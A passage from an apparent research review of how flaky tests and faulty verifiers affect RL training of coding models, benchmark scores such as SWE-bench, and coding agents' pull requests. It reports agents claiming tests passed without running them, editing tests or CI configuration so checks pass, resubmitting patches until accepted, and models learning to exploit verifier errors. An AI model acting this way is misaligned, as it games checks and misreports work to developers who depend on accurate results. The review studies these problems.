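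Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

The studies also differ on which error is worse. Rad and colleagues found false acceptances more harmful, while *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that accuracy fell faster with false rejections. The J / σ formula is consistent with both results, since it implies that false rejections do more harm than false acceptances once a model solves over half of its problems. Task difficulty may therefore explain part of the difference.

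*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to flipping verdicts at random, because real verifiers usually apply fixed rules and make the same mistake each time. In its experiments, models trained on wrong reference answers instead became steadily less accurate as the share of wrong answers grew. The objection applies well to tests that check the wrong thing or never run, but less to flaky tests, which give different results on the same code.

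Extra compute therefore seems a reasonable but partial remedy for random errors, and it can't be relied on against errors that the agent can trigger. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted nearly correct answers, its false acceptance rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then got the same reward, which left almost no signal for further training.

### Correcting the rewards

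If a team knows its verifier's error rates, it can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. One method, called backward correction, replaces each reward r with

corrected reward = (r − false acceptance rate) / J

With a false acceptance rate of 20% and J = 0.70, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. The verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts, so they average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. Incorrect attempts average 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. These averages equal the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

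In GRPO, this adjustment has no effect if the team makes it before normalizing the rewards. It scales and shifts all the rewards in a group equally, and subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels both changes. The team therefore has to make the adjustment after normalizing. Egashira and colleagues remark that it then amounts to a change in the learning rate. It doesn't identify the attempts the verifier misjudged, and dividing by a small J also increases chance variation.

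An alternative, forward correction, needs only the false rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a version that estimates this rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. Forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with a verifier that rejected correct mathematics answers because of their format. With real verifiers, it gained between 1.2 and 2.8 points over uncorrected rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics but only 1.5 on code.

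These methods assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. When *Noisy Data is Destructive* tried forward correction on its wrong reference answers, the method failed even when given the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against an error that the model could learn to exploit.

Flaky tests would also make it less realistic to assume a single false rejection rate for all tasks, because they are concentrated in certain projects. Suppose a flaky test wrongly fails 30% of runs in one repository and none in nine others. The average false rejection rate is 3%, which is wrong for all ten. A team would need a separate estimate for each task and would have to redo it whenever the environment changed.

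To counter systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it on a tenth of the steps restored most of the progress in the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on half the steps. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. Few software projects have a perfect verifier, so the occasional check would have to come from a stricter test suite or a human reviewer.

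Replacing tests with a language model that judges the code removes flaky executions but introduces other errors. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with two such judges. The model reached a best score of 0.871 with the larger judge, close to the 0.900 it reached when trained on test results, but only 0.704 with the smaller one. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the real score fell. Each result comes from a single run.

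### Evidence from agents that work on repositories

Almost all of these experiments used short programs or mathematics questions that a model answers in a single response. Agents that work on repositories take many steps, run large test suites and depend on complicated environments. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that no one has yet studied how verifier errors affect training on agent tasks. *SWE-RM* (2025) comes close. It trained software agents with a model that scores patches without running them, and it reports better results, but it compares different verifiers instead of varying the errors of one.

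Most of the remaining evidence comes from developers describing problems in their own training runs. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that the team first blamed its learning algorithm for repeated training crashes. The developers then examined a sample of early attempts and found that about 16% contained at least one failure of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. A sandbox failure may not change the final verdict, so the share of attempts with a wrong verdict could be lower.

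*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports a large effect in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. While the environment was silently corrupting some attempts, training levelled off at a score of about 47. After the developers stabilised it, comparable runs reached 73 to 74. They also made other changes, which may explain some of the improvement. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes how scoring infrastructure failures as zero makes a broken server look like a lack of skill, and whole families of tasks suffer. Some teams leave such attempts out of training, as *SWE-Master* (2026) does.

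Flaky tests get less attention. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) ran 2,438 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training, three times each and discarded 166 (6.8%) because their results were inconsistent. Most of these depended on things like time zones or the order in which Python listed the items of a set. Three runs would miss many rarer cases, since a test that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all three. The researchers accepted the remaining inconsistency as noise in the reward and didn't measure its effect on training.

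Unreliable results can also mislead an agent during an attempt, when it runs tests to decide what to do next. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random while training a 3-billion-parameter agent, then tested it in an environment without failures. The agent coped with low failure rates, but its results were clearly worse when 10% of tool calls had failed during training. Those failures were visible errors, so the experiment didn't cover how a flaky test can send an agent looking for a bug that isn't there.

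## Do unreliable tests change benchmark scores or which agent looks best?

A benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts into one score, so a single wrong verdict has little effect. With 500 tasks, it moves the score by 0.2 percentage points, which can change the ranking only if two agents are nearly tied. Larger gaps close only if many wrong verdicts favour the same agent.

### Grading the same patches again

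Researchers can measure how reliable the grading is by rerunning the tests on the same agent patches. Ding and colleagues did this with the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own program and compares the resulting versions on SWE-bench Verified tasks. The archive contains 6,006 evaluations, each of one version's patch for one task.

The researchers reran 1,929 evaluations from the 15 versions that mattered most for the archive's final comparisons. They tested each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor, to imitate an overloaded machine. Each run used a fresh container without network access. They later repeated all 11,574 runs on a second machine, then tested the patches there again in newly built container images.

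| Comparison | Evaluations that disagreed | Affected projects |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical runs | 2 (0.10%) | Sphinx |
| Four processors and a quarter of one | The same 2 | Sphinx |
| Archived verdict and reruns | 23 (1.19%) | Sphinx, Astropy, Django |
| First machine and second machine | 10 (0.52%) | Django, Sphinx |
| Old images and rebuilt images | 16 (0.83%) | Astropy, Django, Sphinx |

Except in the first row, the reruns count by majority.

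Flaky tests directly cause rerun instability, which means that identical runs disagree, but this was very rare. Only two evaluations were unstable, and both came from the same task, so counting tasks is safer than counting evaluations. One task in 200 was unstable, and the data are compatible with a true share of up to 2.35%. Three runs also miss most failures that occur only rarely. Cutting the processor time to a sixteenth changed the majority verdict only for the two unstable evaluations.

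Drift, a difference between the archived verdict and the reruns, was over ten times as common. In each of the 23 cases, all six reruns on the first machine agreed with each other and contradicted the archive. The cases fall into three groups:

- Nine evaluations belonged to two Sphinx tasks whose tests fetch a web page. The original runs had network access and the reruns did not.
- Seven belonged to an Astropy task whose list of required tests had changed. In August 2026, the maintainers of one copy of SWE-bench Verified removed a test from the list, but the copy that the Darwin Gödel Machine loads still includes it. The same patch can therefore fail with one copy and pass with the other.
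- Seven belonged to a Django task. These patches passed all 42 runs on the first machine and failed all 42 on the second, where the logs contained database errors like those in the archive. The researchers did not find the cause.

Rerunning tests on one machine can fail to show that they are unreliable. In the Django task, the results were perfectly consistent on each machine, so reruns on only one of them would have given no reason to doubt the results.

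Rebuilding the images changed 16 majority verdicts. Eight were for Astropy patches that failed every time in the old images and passed every time in the new ones. The old and new images had different versions of pytest, and the old logs contained errors that affected the test suite, but Ding and colleagues did not establish that pytest was responsible.

Some of these suites may not have run properly. A scan for logs with no test results, or with mostly errors, flagged 150 of the 1,929 evaluations (7.8%). A broader scan flagged 189, but some of those suites had finished. Neither scan distinguishes a broken environment from a patch that broke the suite. Thirteen evaluations were flagged only in the old images, and eight of them passed in the new ones. SWE-bench normally counts a missing test as a failure, so incomplete runs like these would tend to cause good patches to be rejected.

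The software that reads the logs can also affect the results. A newer version of SWE-bench's grader could not grade any of the 6,006 archived logs because they lacked the markers it requires around the test output. After the researchers added the markers, every verdict matched the older grader's.

### Why the best agent stayed the same

None of these changes affected which agent version came first. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and substituting the unstable results at most reduced the lead from 13 tasks to 12. The full system also stayed ahead of a variant without self-improvement, whose best version had solved 23 of 59 tasks, and a variant without open-ended exploration, whose best version had solved 14 of 60.

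The runner-up trailed by 13 tasks, so it could have tied only if at least 13 verdicts had changed in its favour, through failures for the leader or extra passes for itself. Only two evaluations were unstable, too few to close that gap. Ding and colleagues knew the margin beforehand and predicted, in a plan fixed before they collected the data, that the winner would not change. Their result doesn't show whether a lead of one or two tasks would also survive this much instability.

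For the top two versions, the gains and losses from drifted verdicts cancelled out. The 23 drifted verdicts could have distorted the results more if they had all changed in the same direction. The comparison with the variant that lacked self-improvement was closer, since seven changed verdicts could have reversed it. It held partly because 22 of the 23 drifted verdicts belonged to the full system and none to that variant.

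The study also can't show whether unreliable tests affected which versions the Darwin Gödel Machine kept and tested further. It makes these choices repeatedly, often from few results. In the released code, a new version must solve four of its first ten tasks before it gets a larger set. One chance failure can therefore end the evaluation of a version that should have narrowly qualified, and none of its possible successors will appear in the archive.

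Ding and colleagues could not reconstruct these decisions, because 38 of the 89 modified versions in the archive had fewer early successes than the released rule requires. Testing the effect would require rerunning the whole search and letting each new verdict influence the next choice.

### How stable are the reference patches?

The replay covered only three projects, but repeated runs of the reference patches covered all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to the Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026), 491 patches passed all ten runs, two passed nine, and seven failed every time.

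By this measure, 0.4% of the tasks were unstable, close to the one in 200 in the replay. Ten runs are too few to find every rare failure, but enough to rule out widespread ones. If each of the 493 patches that could pass had failed by chance in 1% of runs, about 47 would have failed at least once.

The seven permanent failures limit the reference patches to a score of 98.6%. If all agents are tested in the same environment, these failures lower their scores by much the same amount, so they shouldn't affect the ranking much. Comparing agents tested by different teams is less reliable. In the group's first setup, only 454 reference patches passed. Downloading the official images again raised this to 481, and moving off the company network, where a proxy had interfered with some tests, helped further. The initial setup therefore caused about 39 tasks to fail, whereas chance caused at most two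 failures.

Some testers leave out unreliable tasks. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* lists 484 tasks in use and 16 excluded because they don't run reliably on the research group's machines. The exclusion could in theory change a score by up to 3.2 percentage points. In one example, it changed GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so scores under the same benchmark name don't always cover the same tasks.

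Less mature benchmarks can be far less stable. FeatBench has 156 tasks in which agents add features to Python projects. With its original software, an average of 37% of the reference patches passed. The patches for Conan, a project that supplies about a third of the tasks, failed every time, apparently because of a configuration problem. After a first round of repairs to the environment, the average rose to 83%, but only 66 tasks passed in all 20 runs.

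Those repairs nearly doubled GPT-5's score, from 21.8% to 41.0%. The Centre for Software Excellence eventually raised the reference patches' score to 99.8% by switching evaluation software, installing missing libraries, adjusting memory limits, isolating tests that interfered with each other and removing one task. A low score on the original FeatBench could therefore be due more to the environment than to the agent.

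### When grading without a network rejects good patches

A stable environment can still cause some correct patches to fail. Benchmark maintainers reasonably cut off network access during grading, because agents have used it to retrieve solutions and downloaded libraries can change. But a correct patch may then fail because it needs a library that the grader doesn't have.

Ding and colleagues tested this on the first version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that includes several programming languages. They regraded patches that the official grader had accepted, this time using its offline option. Offline grading rejected none of the 281 patches they could evaluate. However, the option changes the setup only for Go, whose tools can download libraries when the tests run. The two setups were identical for the 222 patches in other languages, so the result is based on the 59 Go patches.

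If the option wrongly rejects a share r of such patches, and the patches are independent, the chance of seeing no rejections among n patches is

(1 − r)^n

If the true rejection rate were 4.95%, 59 independent patches would all be accepted 5% of the time, so 4.95% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The study set out to test for a rejection rate of 3%, which would still produce 59 acceptances in a row about 17% of the time. Pushing the upper limit below 3% would have required 99 independent patches with no rejections.

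The 59 patches weren't fully independent because they covered only 25 tasks, and patches for the same task often need the same libraries. Counting tasks instead of patches gives an upper limit of 11.29% for the share of tasks with a rejection. Testing all 91 available Go tasks and finding no rejections would still have left an upper limit of 3.24%.

The researchers tried to extend the study to 63 more Go tasks, but an intermittent crash made this part inconclusive under the rules they had set in advance. Two accepted patches each failed one of three offline runs. The reference patch for one of those tasks hit the same crash in the normal setup, so the researchers could not attribute the failures to the offline option.

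The main experiment also included 112 patches that the official grader had rejected. Nine of them, or 8%, passed every rerun in every setup. The researchers didn't investigate why, so the official grader may have wrongly rejected them, or differences between the two environments may have changed the results. This is much more disagreement than the replay showed between identical runs.

Giving the grader the reference patch's libraries does not fully solve the problem. In the tasks that Ding and colleagues deliberately selected, such a grader rejected 6 of 15 accepted patches. The six came from three tasks and four models. For one task in Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, three models each used a version of a small library that the reference solution did not include. All six patches failed all three runs, then passed all three once the grader had the libraries they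 needed.

These rejections would look like ordinary failures on a leaderboard. They would most affect agents that choose different libraries than the original developers did.

### How small are the gaps between leading agents?

Whether instability can change a ranking also depends on how close the scores are. The table uses June 2026 scores reported by R&D World (2026) and results from an August 2026 test on 339 tasks in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Each row lists the top four models from one source.

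| Tasks | Leading scores | Gaps in points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5%, 95.0%, 93.9%, 88.6% | 0.5, 1.1, 5.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3%, 80.0%, 77.8%, 69.2% | 0.3, 2.2, 8.6 |
| Peng and colleagues' selection | 87.3%, 83.2%, 82.0%, 81.4% | 4.1, 1.2, 0.6 |

The unstable tasks are 0.4% of the total, so they could lower a score by at most 0.4 points, which is similar to the smallest gaps. But the two unstable reference patches each failed only one run in ten, so an agent with equally good patches for both tasks would lose 0.04 points on average.

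If two agents with such patches would otherwise score the same, the unstable tasks would separate them in about 31% of comparisons, nearly always by one task. If one agent should lead by one task, chance would produce a tie about 15% of the time and put the other agent ahead less than 1% of the time. A lead of 1 point, or five tasks, would be safe from this source of error.

The agents' own randomness is a much larger problem than flaky tests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models, each with two sets of supporting software. A single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at a setting meant to minimise randomness. These figures include any effect of flaky tests, but the replay suggests that most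 of the variation comes from agents writing different patches each time.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, two equally good agents would differ by more than 4.2 points in about 5% of single-run comparisons. Averaging ten runs per agent would reduce that threshold to 1.3 points, which is still larger than the gap between first and second place on SWE-bench Verified.

The machine running the tests also affects the results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents complete on a command line. When the system shut down any container that exceeded the recommended resources, 5.8% of attempts ended in an infrastructure error. Tripling the limit cut this to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

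With no limits, the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest setting. Only part of this gain came from fewer crashes. The benchmark also became easier, because the agent could install large libraries and use methods that needed more memory. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match.

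### Tests that are wrong every time

In SWE-bench, tests that give the same wrong result every time seem far more common than flaky tests, and reruns can't reveal them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

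That is about 82 tasks, compared with the two whose reference patches gave inconsistent results. The reviewers looked only at tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but those 82 alone make up 16% of it.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The reference patch creates this function, but the bug report never mentions it, so a correct patch that uses another name fails with an import error.

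In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three that the original developers fixed together. In both examples, the reference patch passes and a reasonable alternative fails every time the tests run.

Such flaws can change the ranking because some models have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the bug report did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. A strict test may therefore accept a patch from a model that remembers the original fix and reject an equally good one from a model that doesn't.

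In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

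Besides strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Broken tasks can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent can earn at most 70 points from sound tasks, so at least 10 points of the leading score of 80.3% came from broken ones.

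These estimates depend on human judgement about what a description implies, and the two reviews often disagreed about which flaw a task had. OpenAI also competes on the benchmark, where its GPT-5.5 was well behind the leaders in June. But the estimates could also be too low, because the detailed reviews covered only flagged tasks and could have missed flaws in the other 445.

Correcting stable errors has changed a leaderboard. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, with disagreements checked by hand. It also repaired the log parser, which had sometimes mistaken a test's description for its name. Together, these changes exposed 169 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted. Eleven entries, or 24.4% of the leaderboard, changed rank, and the agents in first and second place became tied. The agents and the parser in that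 study are now old. The replay of the Darwin Gödel Machine archive found no comparable effect from flaky tests.

### Newer versions of the benchmarks

The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro released a second version in September 2026, with 642 tasks and new container images. Ding and colleagues, who did not test this version, say the maintainers report that the reference patch passes on all 642 tasks. This is good evidence that the environments work, but the reference patch would also pass a test that requires its exact function names. The new version has 89 fewer tasks than the first, while OpenAI's estimate implies that about 220 of the original tasks were broken, so the maintainers can't have removed all the broken ones. They may have repaired others.

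DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer programming tasks, offers some evidence that repairing a benchmark need not change how models rank. For version 1.1, released in June 2026, the developers removed flaky tests from some tasks, fixed problems caused by changing libraries and began grading each agent's code in a clean environment. DeepSWE (2026) reports that overall pass rates and the order of the models stayed close to those in the first version. The developers made these changes together, so the effect of removing flaky tests alone is unknown.

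Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks that had flaky or badly specified instructions, environments or graders. It also gave agents eight hours per task, so that the strongest models rarely run out of time. Testers must now rerun agents on the tasks when the first part of the version number changes, but need only regrade the existing work when the second part changes.

A change to the third number lets testers keep their old scores. Terminal-Bench counts repairing a flaky reference solution and pinning a library to a set version as changes of this kind. Repairing the solution seems safe because it doesn't affect how the grader treats agents. Pinning a library is safe only if the chosen version gives the same verdicts as the versions used in earlier runs. The rebuilt SWE-bench images show that a new environment can change some verdicts.

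## How do unreliable tests affect the code agents submit and the changes that get merged?

Besides distorting scores, a wrong test result can change the code an agent writes if the agent sees it while working.

Suppose an agent correctly fixes how an online shop displays dates, then runs the test suite. A payment test fails because a server answered too slowly. The agent might respond in several ways:

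- It could rerun the test, which will probably pass. This is the right response here, but it would hide a real fault that shows only some of the time.
- It could edit the payment code, which was correct. If the test fails in 20% of runs, even a useless edit will seem to work four times out of five, and it will then end up in the patch.
- It could change the test. A longer time limit may be a sensible repair, but skipping the test removes the check.
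- It could leave the test alone and tell the developer that the failure looks unrelated. The developer then has to decide whether to believe it.

No published experiment seems to have given coding agents deliberately flaky test results and counted their responses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a nondeterministic test can push successive revisions further from correct behaviour, but does not measure how often this happens. Meta uses an agent to repair failing tests. According to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), an engineer there thought that one of the agent's code changes was a response to a test that was almost certainly flaky, but a single comment can't show how common the problem is.

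### Dismissing failures and giving in to false alarms

Related experiments suggest that agents err in both directions. In *FeatureArc* (2026), ten agents extended software features over several stages. They chose which tests to run, and hidden tests then checked each stage. The agent's last test run failed in 367 stages. The agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of them (87.5%), but it had run the same test on the code it started from in only 23 of those 321.

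Some of these explanations may have been right. Of the stages that ended on a failing test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 52.7% of those that ended on a passing one. But the figures imply that at least 48% of the dismissals came in stages that failed the hidden tests, though the dismissed failure wasn't necessarily the cause. The results don't separate flaky failures from persistent ones.

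Running a failing test on the starting code is a good way for an agent to check whether the failure predates its patch. This works less well for flaky tests, because a test that fails 20% of the time will usually pass a single run on the starting code, and the agent may wrongly blame its patch.

Agents also change correct code when someone tells them it is broken. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When the agents had to record, before replying, which claims they had tested, the rate fell to between 23% and 50%. Telling agents to stand firm instead led one model to ignore more than half of the valid bug reports about unfinished work. The mistaken complaints came from a user, and agents may react differently to a failing test.

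A team can at least warn the agent that a test might be wrong. *ExecCritic* (2026), a system in which agents repair code using feedback from generated tests, tells the agent that a test may be incomplete, too specific or wrong, and that an operational error is not evidence against the patch. It also forbids the agent to edit test files. The warning seems sensible, but its effect on flaky failures is unknown.

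If an agent decides that a failure doesn't matter, the developer still needs to know about the failure. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with the commands they had run, over 18 runs per agent. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Five of Gemini CLI's runs and two of Claude Code's had one of these problems, while most agents had none. *AgentLens* (2026) found unverifiable or overstated claims about checks in 13 of 32 reviews of agents' work. Some agents had reported clean checks after explicit failures.

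### Submitting the same patch again

An agent can also resubmit its patch until the verifier accepts it. Suppose half of all patches are correct, and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones and wrongly accepts 10% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 patches submitted once each, the verifier accepts 475 correct and 50 incorrect ones, so 90.5% of accepted patches are correct.

Now suppose the agent may submit each patch up to five times and stops once one submission passes. If errors are independent between runs, almost every correct patch passes, but an incorrect patch has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of passing too. The verifier then accepts about 500 correct and 205 incorrect patches, so only 71% of the accepted patches are correct.

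For up to n submissions, the share is

share correct = (1 − 0.05^n) / [(1 − 0.05^n) + (1 − 0.9^n)]

| Submissions allowed | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches accepted | Accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 99.75% | 19% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 27% | 78.7% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 41% | 70.9% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 65% | 60.6% |

The second submission lets through nearly all the correct patches that the verifier rejected the first time. Later submissions mostly let through more incorrect ones. With no limit on submissions, every patch would eventually pass, and the share of passing patches that are correct would fall to 50%, the same as with no tests.

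### Why resubmitting doesn't correct a fixed error

If the verifier instead gives the same wrong result for a patch every time, resubmitting has no effect. The verifier keeps accepting the same 50 incorrect patches and rejecting the same 25 correct ones, so 90.5% of accepted patches are still correct.

A missing library can cause a correct patch to be rejected. In one task described in *SWE-Next* (2026), an agent changed the code and reran the tests, but a required test still failed because the environment lacked the Python module contextvars. Submitting the same patch again in that environment would have produced the same error.

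A fixed false acceptance occurs when no test covers the bug. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests to change the same software. In 38.5% of first failures, all the tests for the new request passed and only earlier behaviour broke. A grader that ran only the new tests would accept such a patch every time the agent submitted it.

In practice, flaky tests reject correct patches mostly at random, while weak or missing tests mostly let the same incorrect patches through on every run. If all the errors in the example followed this pattern, allowing five submissions would raise the share of correct patches from 90.5% to 90.9%. Resubmitting an unchanged patch is therefore most dangerous when the patch contains an intermittent bug.

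However, agents usually change the code between submissions. Suppose an agent can't solve half of its tasks, and each new wrong version has an independent 10% chance of containing only bugs that the tests miss. With five attempts at each of those tasks, it has a 41% chance of getting a wrong patch accepted, as in the table, even though the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same patch. A fixed gap in the tests can thus let in more bad patches as the agent tries different ones.

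Many repair systems give the agent several chances to pass the tests because this produces more successes. ExecCritic allows up to five revisions and submits a patch as soon as it passes. On Meta's internal benchmark, letting the agent see test results after each edit raised its solve rate from 28.5% to 43.9%. Running it five times and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded raised the rate to 61.0%. Both rates count a task as solved when the originally failing tests pass, so some of the extra successes could be wrong patches that the tests missed or that passed by luck because a test was flaky.

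### Failing checks and merge decisions

Once an agent opens a pull request, developers can override the tests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by five agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Developers merged 71.5% of them.

Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging, where the odds are the chance of a merge divided by the chance of no merge. A pull request with an average 71% chance of merging would have about a 68% chance with one failed check and about a 53% chance with five. The failed checks may not be the cause, since changes that fail checks may also have other problems. The checks include builds and code-style rules as well as tests.

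Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, examined the checks on 6,337 accepted agent pull requests from before August 2025. They compared each project's core developers, who contribute the most, with its peripheral developers.

| State of the checks | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| At least one did not succeed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
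| No checks ran | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Weighted by the number of pull requests, about 19% of accepted changes had an unsuccessful check and 18% had no checks. The table doesn't account for about a fifth of the pull requests in each group. It also doesn't show how many had a failing test, because Cynthia and colleagues count every result other than success as a failure, including skipped and cancelled checks. A pull request with nine passes and one deliberate skip would therefore count as failing.

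In one example, a developer asked GitHub's Copilot agent to convert a set of user-interface tests. The agent reported that all tests were passing while CI was still failing. After more attempts, it changed the tests to match how the component behaved, and they passed. The developer then merged the change with two integration checks still failing. Matching the tests to the component may have been right, since the task was to convert tests, but the same edit would hide a bug if the component was wrong.

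Researchers have also read rejected pull requests to find out why developers turned them down. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) and *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covered only bug fixes, while Ehsani and colleagues included other kinds of change.

| Study | Rejected pull requests | Rejected over tests or CI | What the category covers |
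|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 99 (17%) | Failed builds, tests or deployment checks attributed to the change |
| *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* | 326 | 59 (18%) | Failures of existing or new tests |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 21 (7%) | Test failures and infrastructure problems |

Of the 59 rejections in the second row, 50 involved the same agent, so 18% is a poor estimate for agents in general. Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for 151 of the 306 rejections they studied. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) could not explain 33.1% of 353 rejections and attributed another 31.2% to reasons such as duplicate or inactive pull requests.

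None of these figures shows how many good changes developers rejected because of flaky tests. Finding out would require rerunning the failed checks on the same code, and preferably also on the code before the change. Ehsani and colleagues tried to count only failures that the pull request had caused, but without reruns, an unexplained flaky failure can look like the agent's fault.

GitHub's records can also hide flaky failures. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues found that the standard data contain only the last attempt of each workflow run. If a developer reruns a failed workflow and it passes, the failure disappears unless researchers retrieve the earlier attempts separately. Studies that look only at the final status may therefore miss flaky failures that someone reran and count the rest as ordinary failures.

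Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues also cite a study of Java projects, which found that rerunning a whole workflow changed the outcome about a third of the time, mostly because of flaky tests and outside dependencies. That share covers only workflows that developers chose to rerun, not failures on agents' pull requests in general.

### When agents change the CI configuration

An agent can affect whether CI passes without editing any test, by changing the configuration files that determine which tests run and when a failure counts. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found changes to these files in 2,383 of 33,580 agent pull requests (7.1%), though they made up only 1.1% of all file changes.

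Developers merged 67.8% of the agents' pull requests that changed CI configuration and 71.8% of the others. The workflows succeeded about equally often (75.6% and 74.9%). Ghaleb takes this as a sign that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. But a workflow can also succeed because the new configuration runs fewer tests or ignores their failures. Most of the edits may be harmless ones, such as adding a workflow, but the counts don't show how many weakened a check.

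### How much of the new code do tests execute?

Even a stable suite that runs in full may never execute the lines an agent has changed. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests that developers had merged. They removed any test changes the agents had made, then measured how many of the agents' changed lines the existing tests executed. These tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they executed none.

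A test normally can't catch a bug in a line it never executes. If every changed line were equally likely to contain a bug, the existing Python tests could catch at most about 27% of those bugs, even if they never failed by chance. They would catch fewer in practice, because a test can execute a faulty line without checking its result.

Agents sometimes add their own tests, but about half of their pull requests that changed the program's code included no test changes. Where agents did change tests, average coverage of the new lines rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage improved in only 35.9% of these Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

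Error-handling code had especially poor coverage. Tests missed 81% of new Python lines in error-catching blocks and 86% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. This code often runs only when something goes wrong, such as a lost connection, so a normal test run may never reach it.

### Do agents delete or disable tests more often than people?

The best comparison so far suggests that agents delete tests less often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, including 18,375 pull requests that agents had taken part in. It compared pull requests of similar size within the same project, because projects that use agents a lot may have different testing habits. The table gives its estimates for a typical project.

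| Pull requests that delete at least one test | With agents | Without detected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request changes only tests | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Deleted test uses code that the pull request changes | 3.7% | 4.6% |
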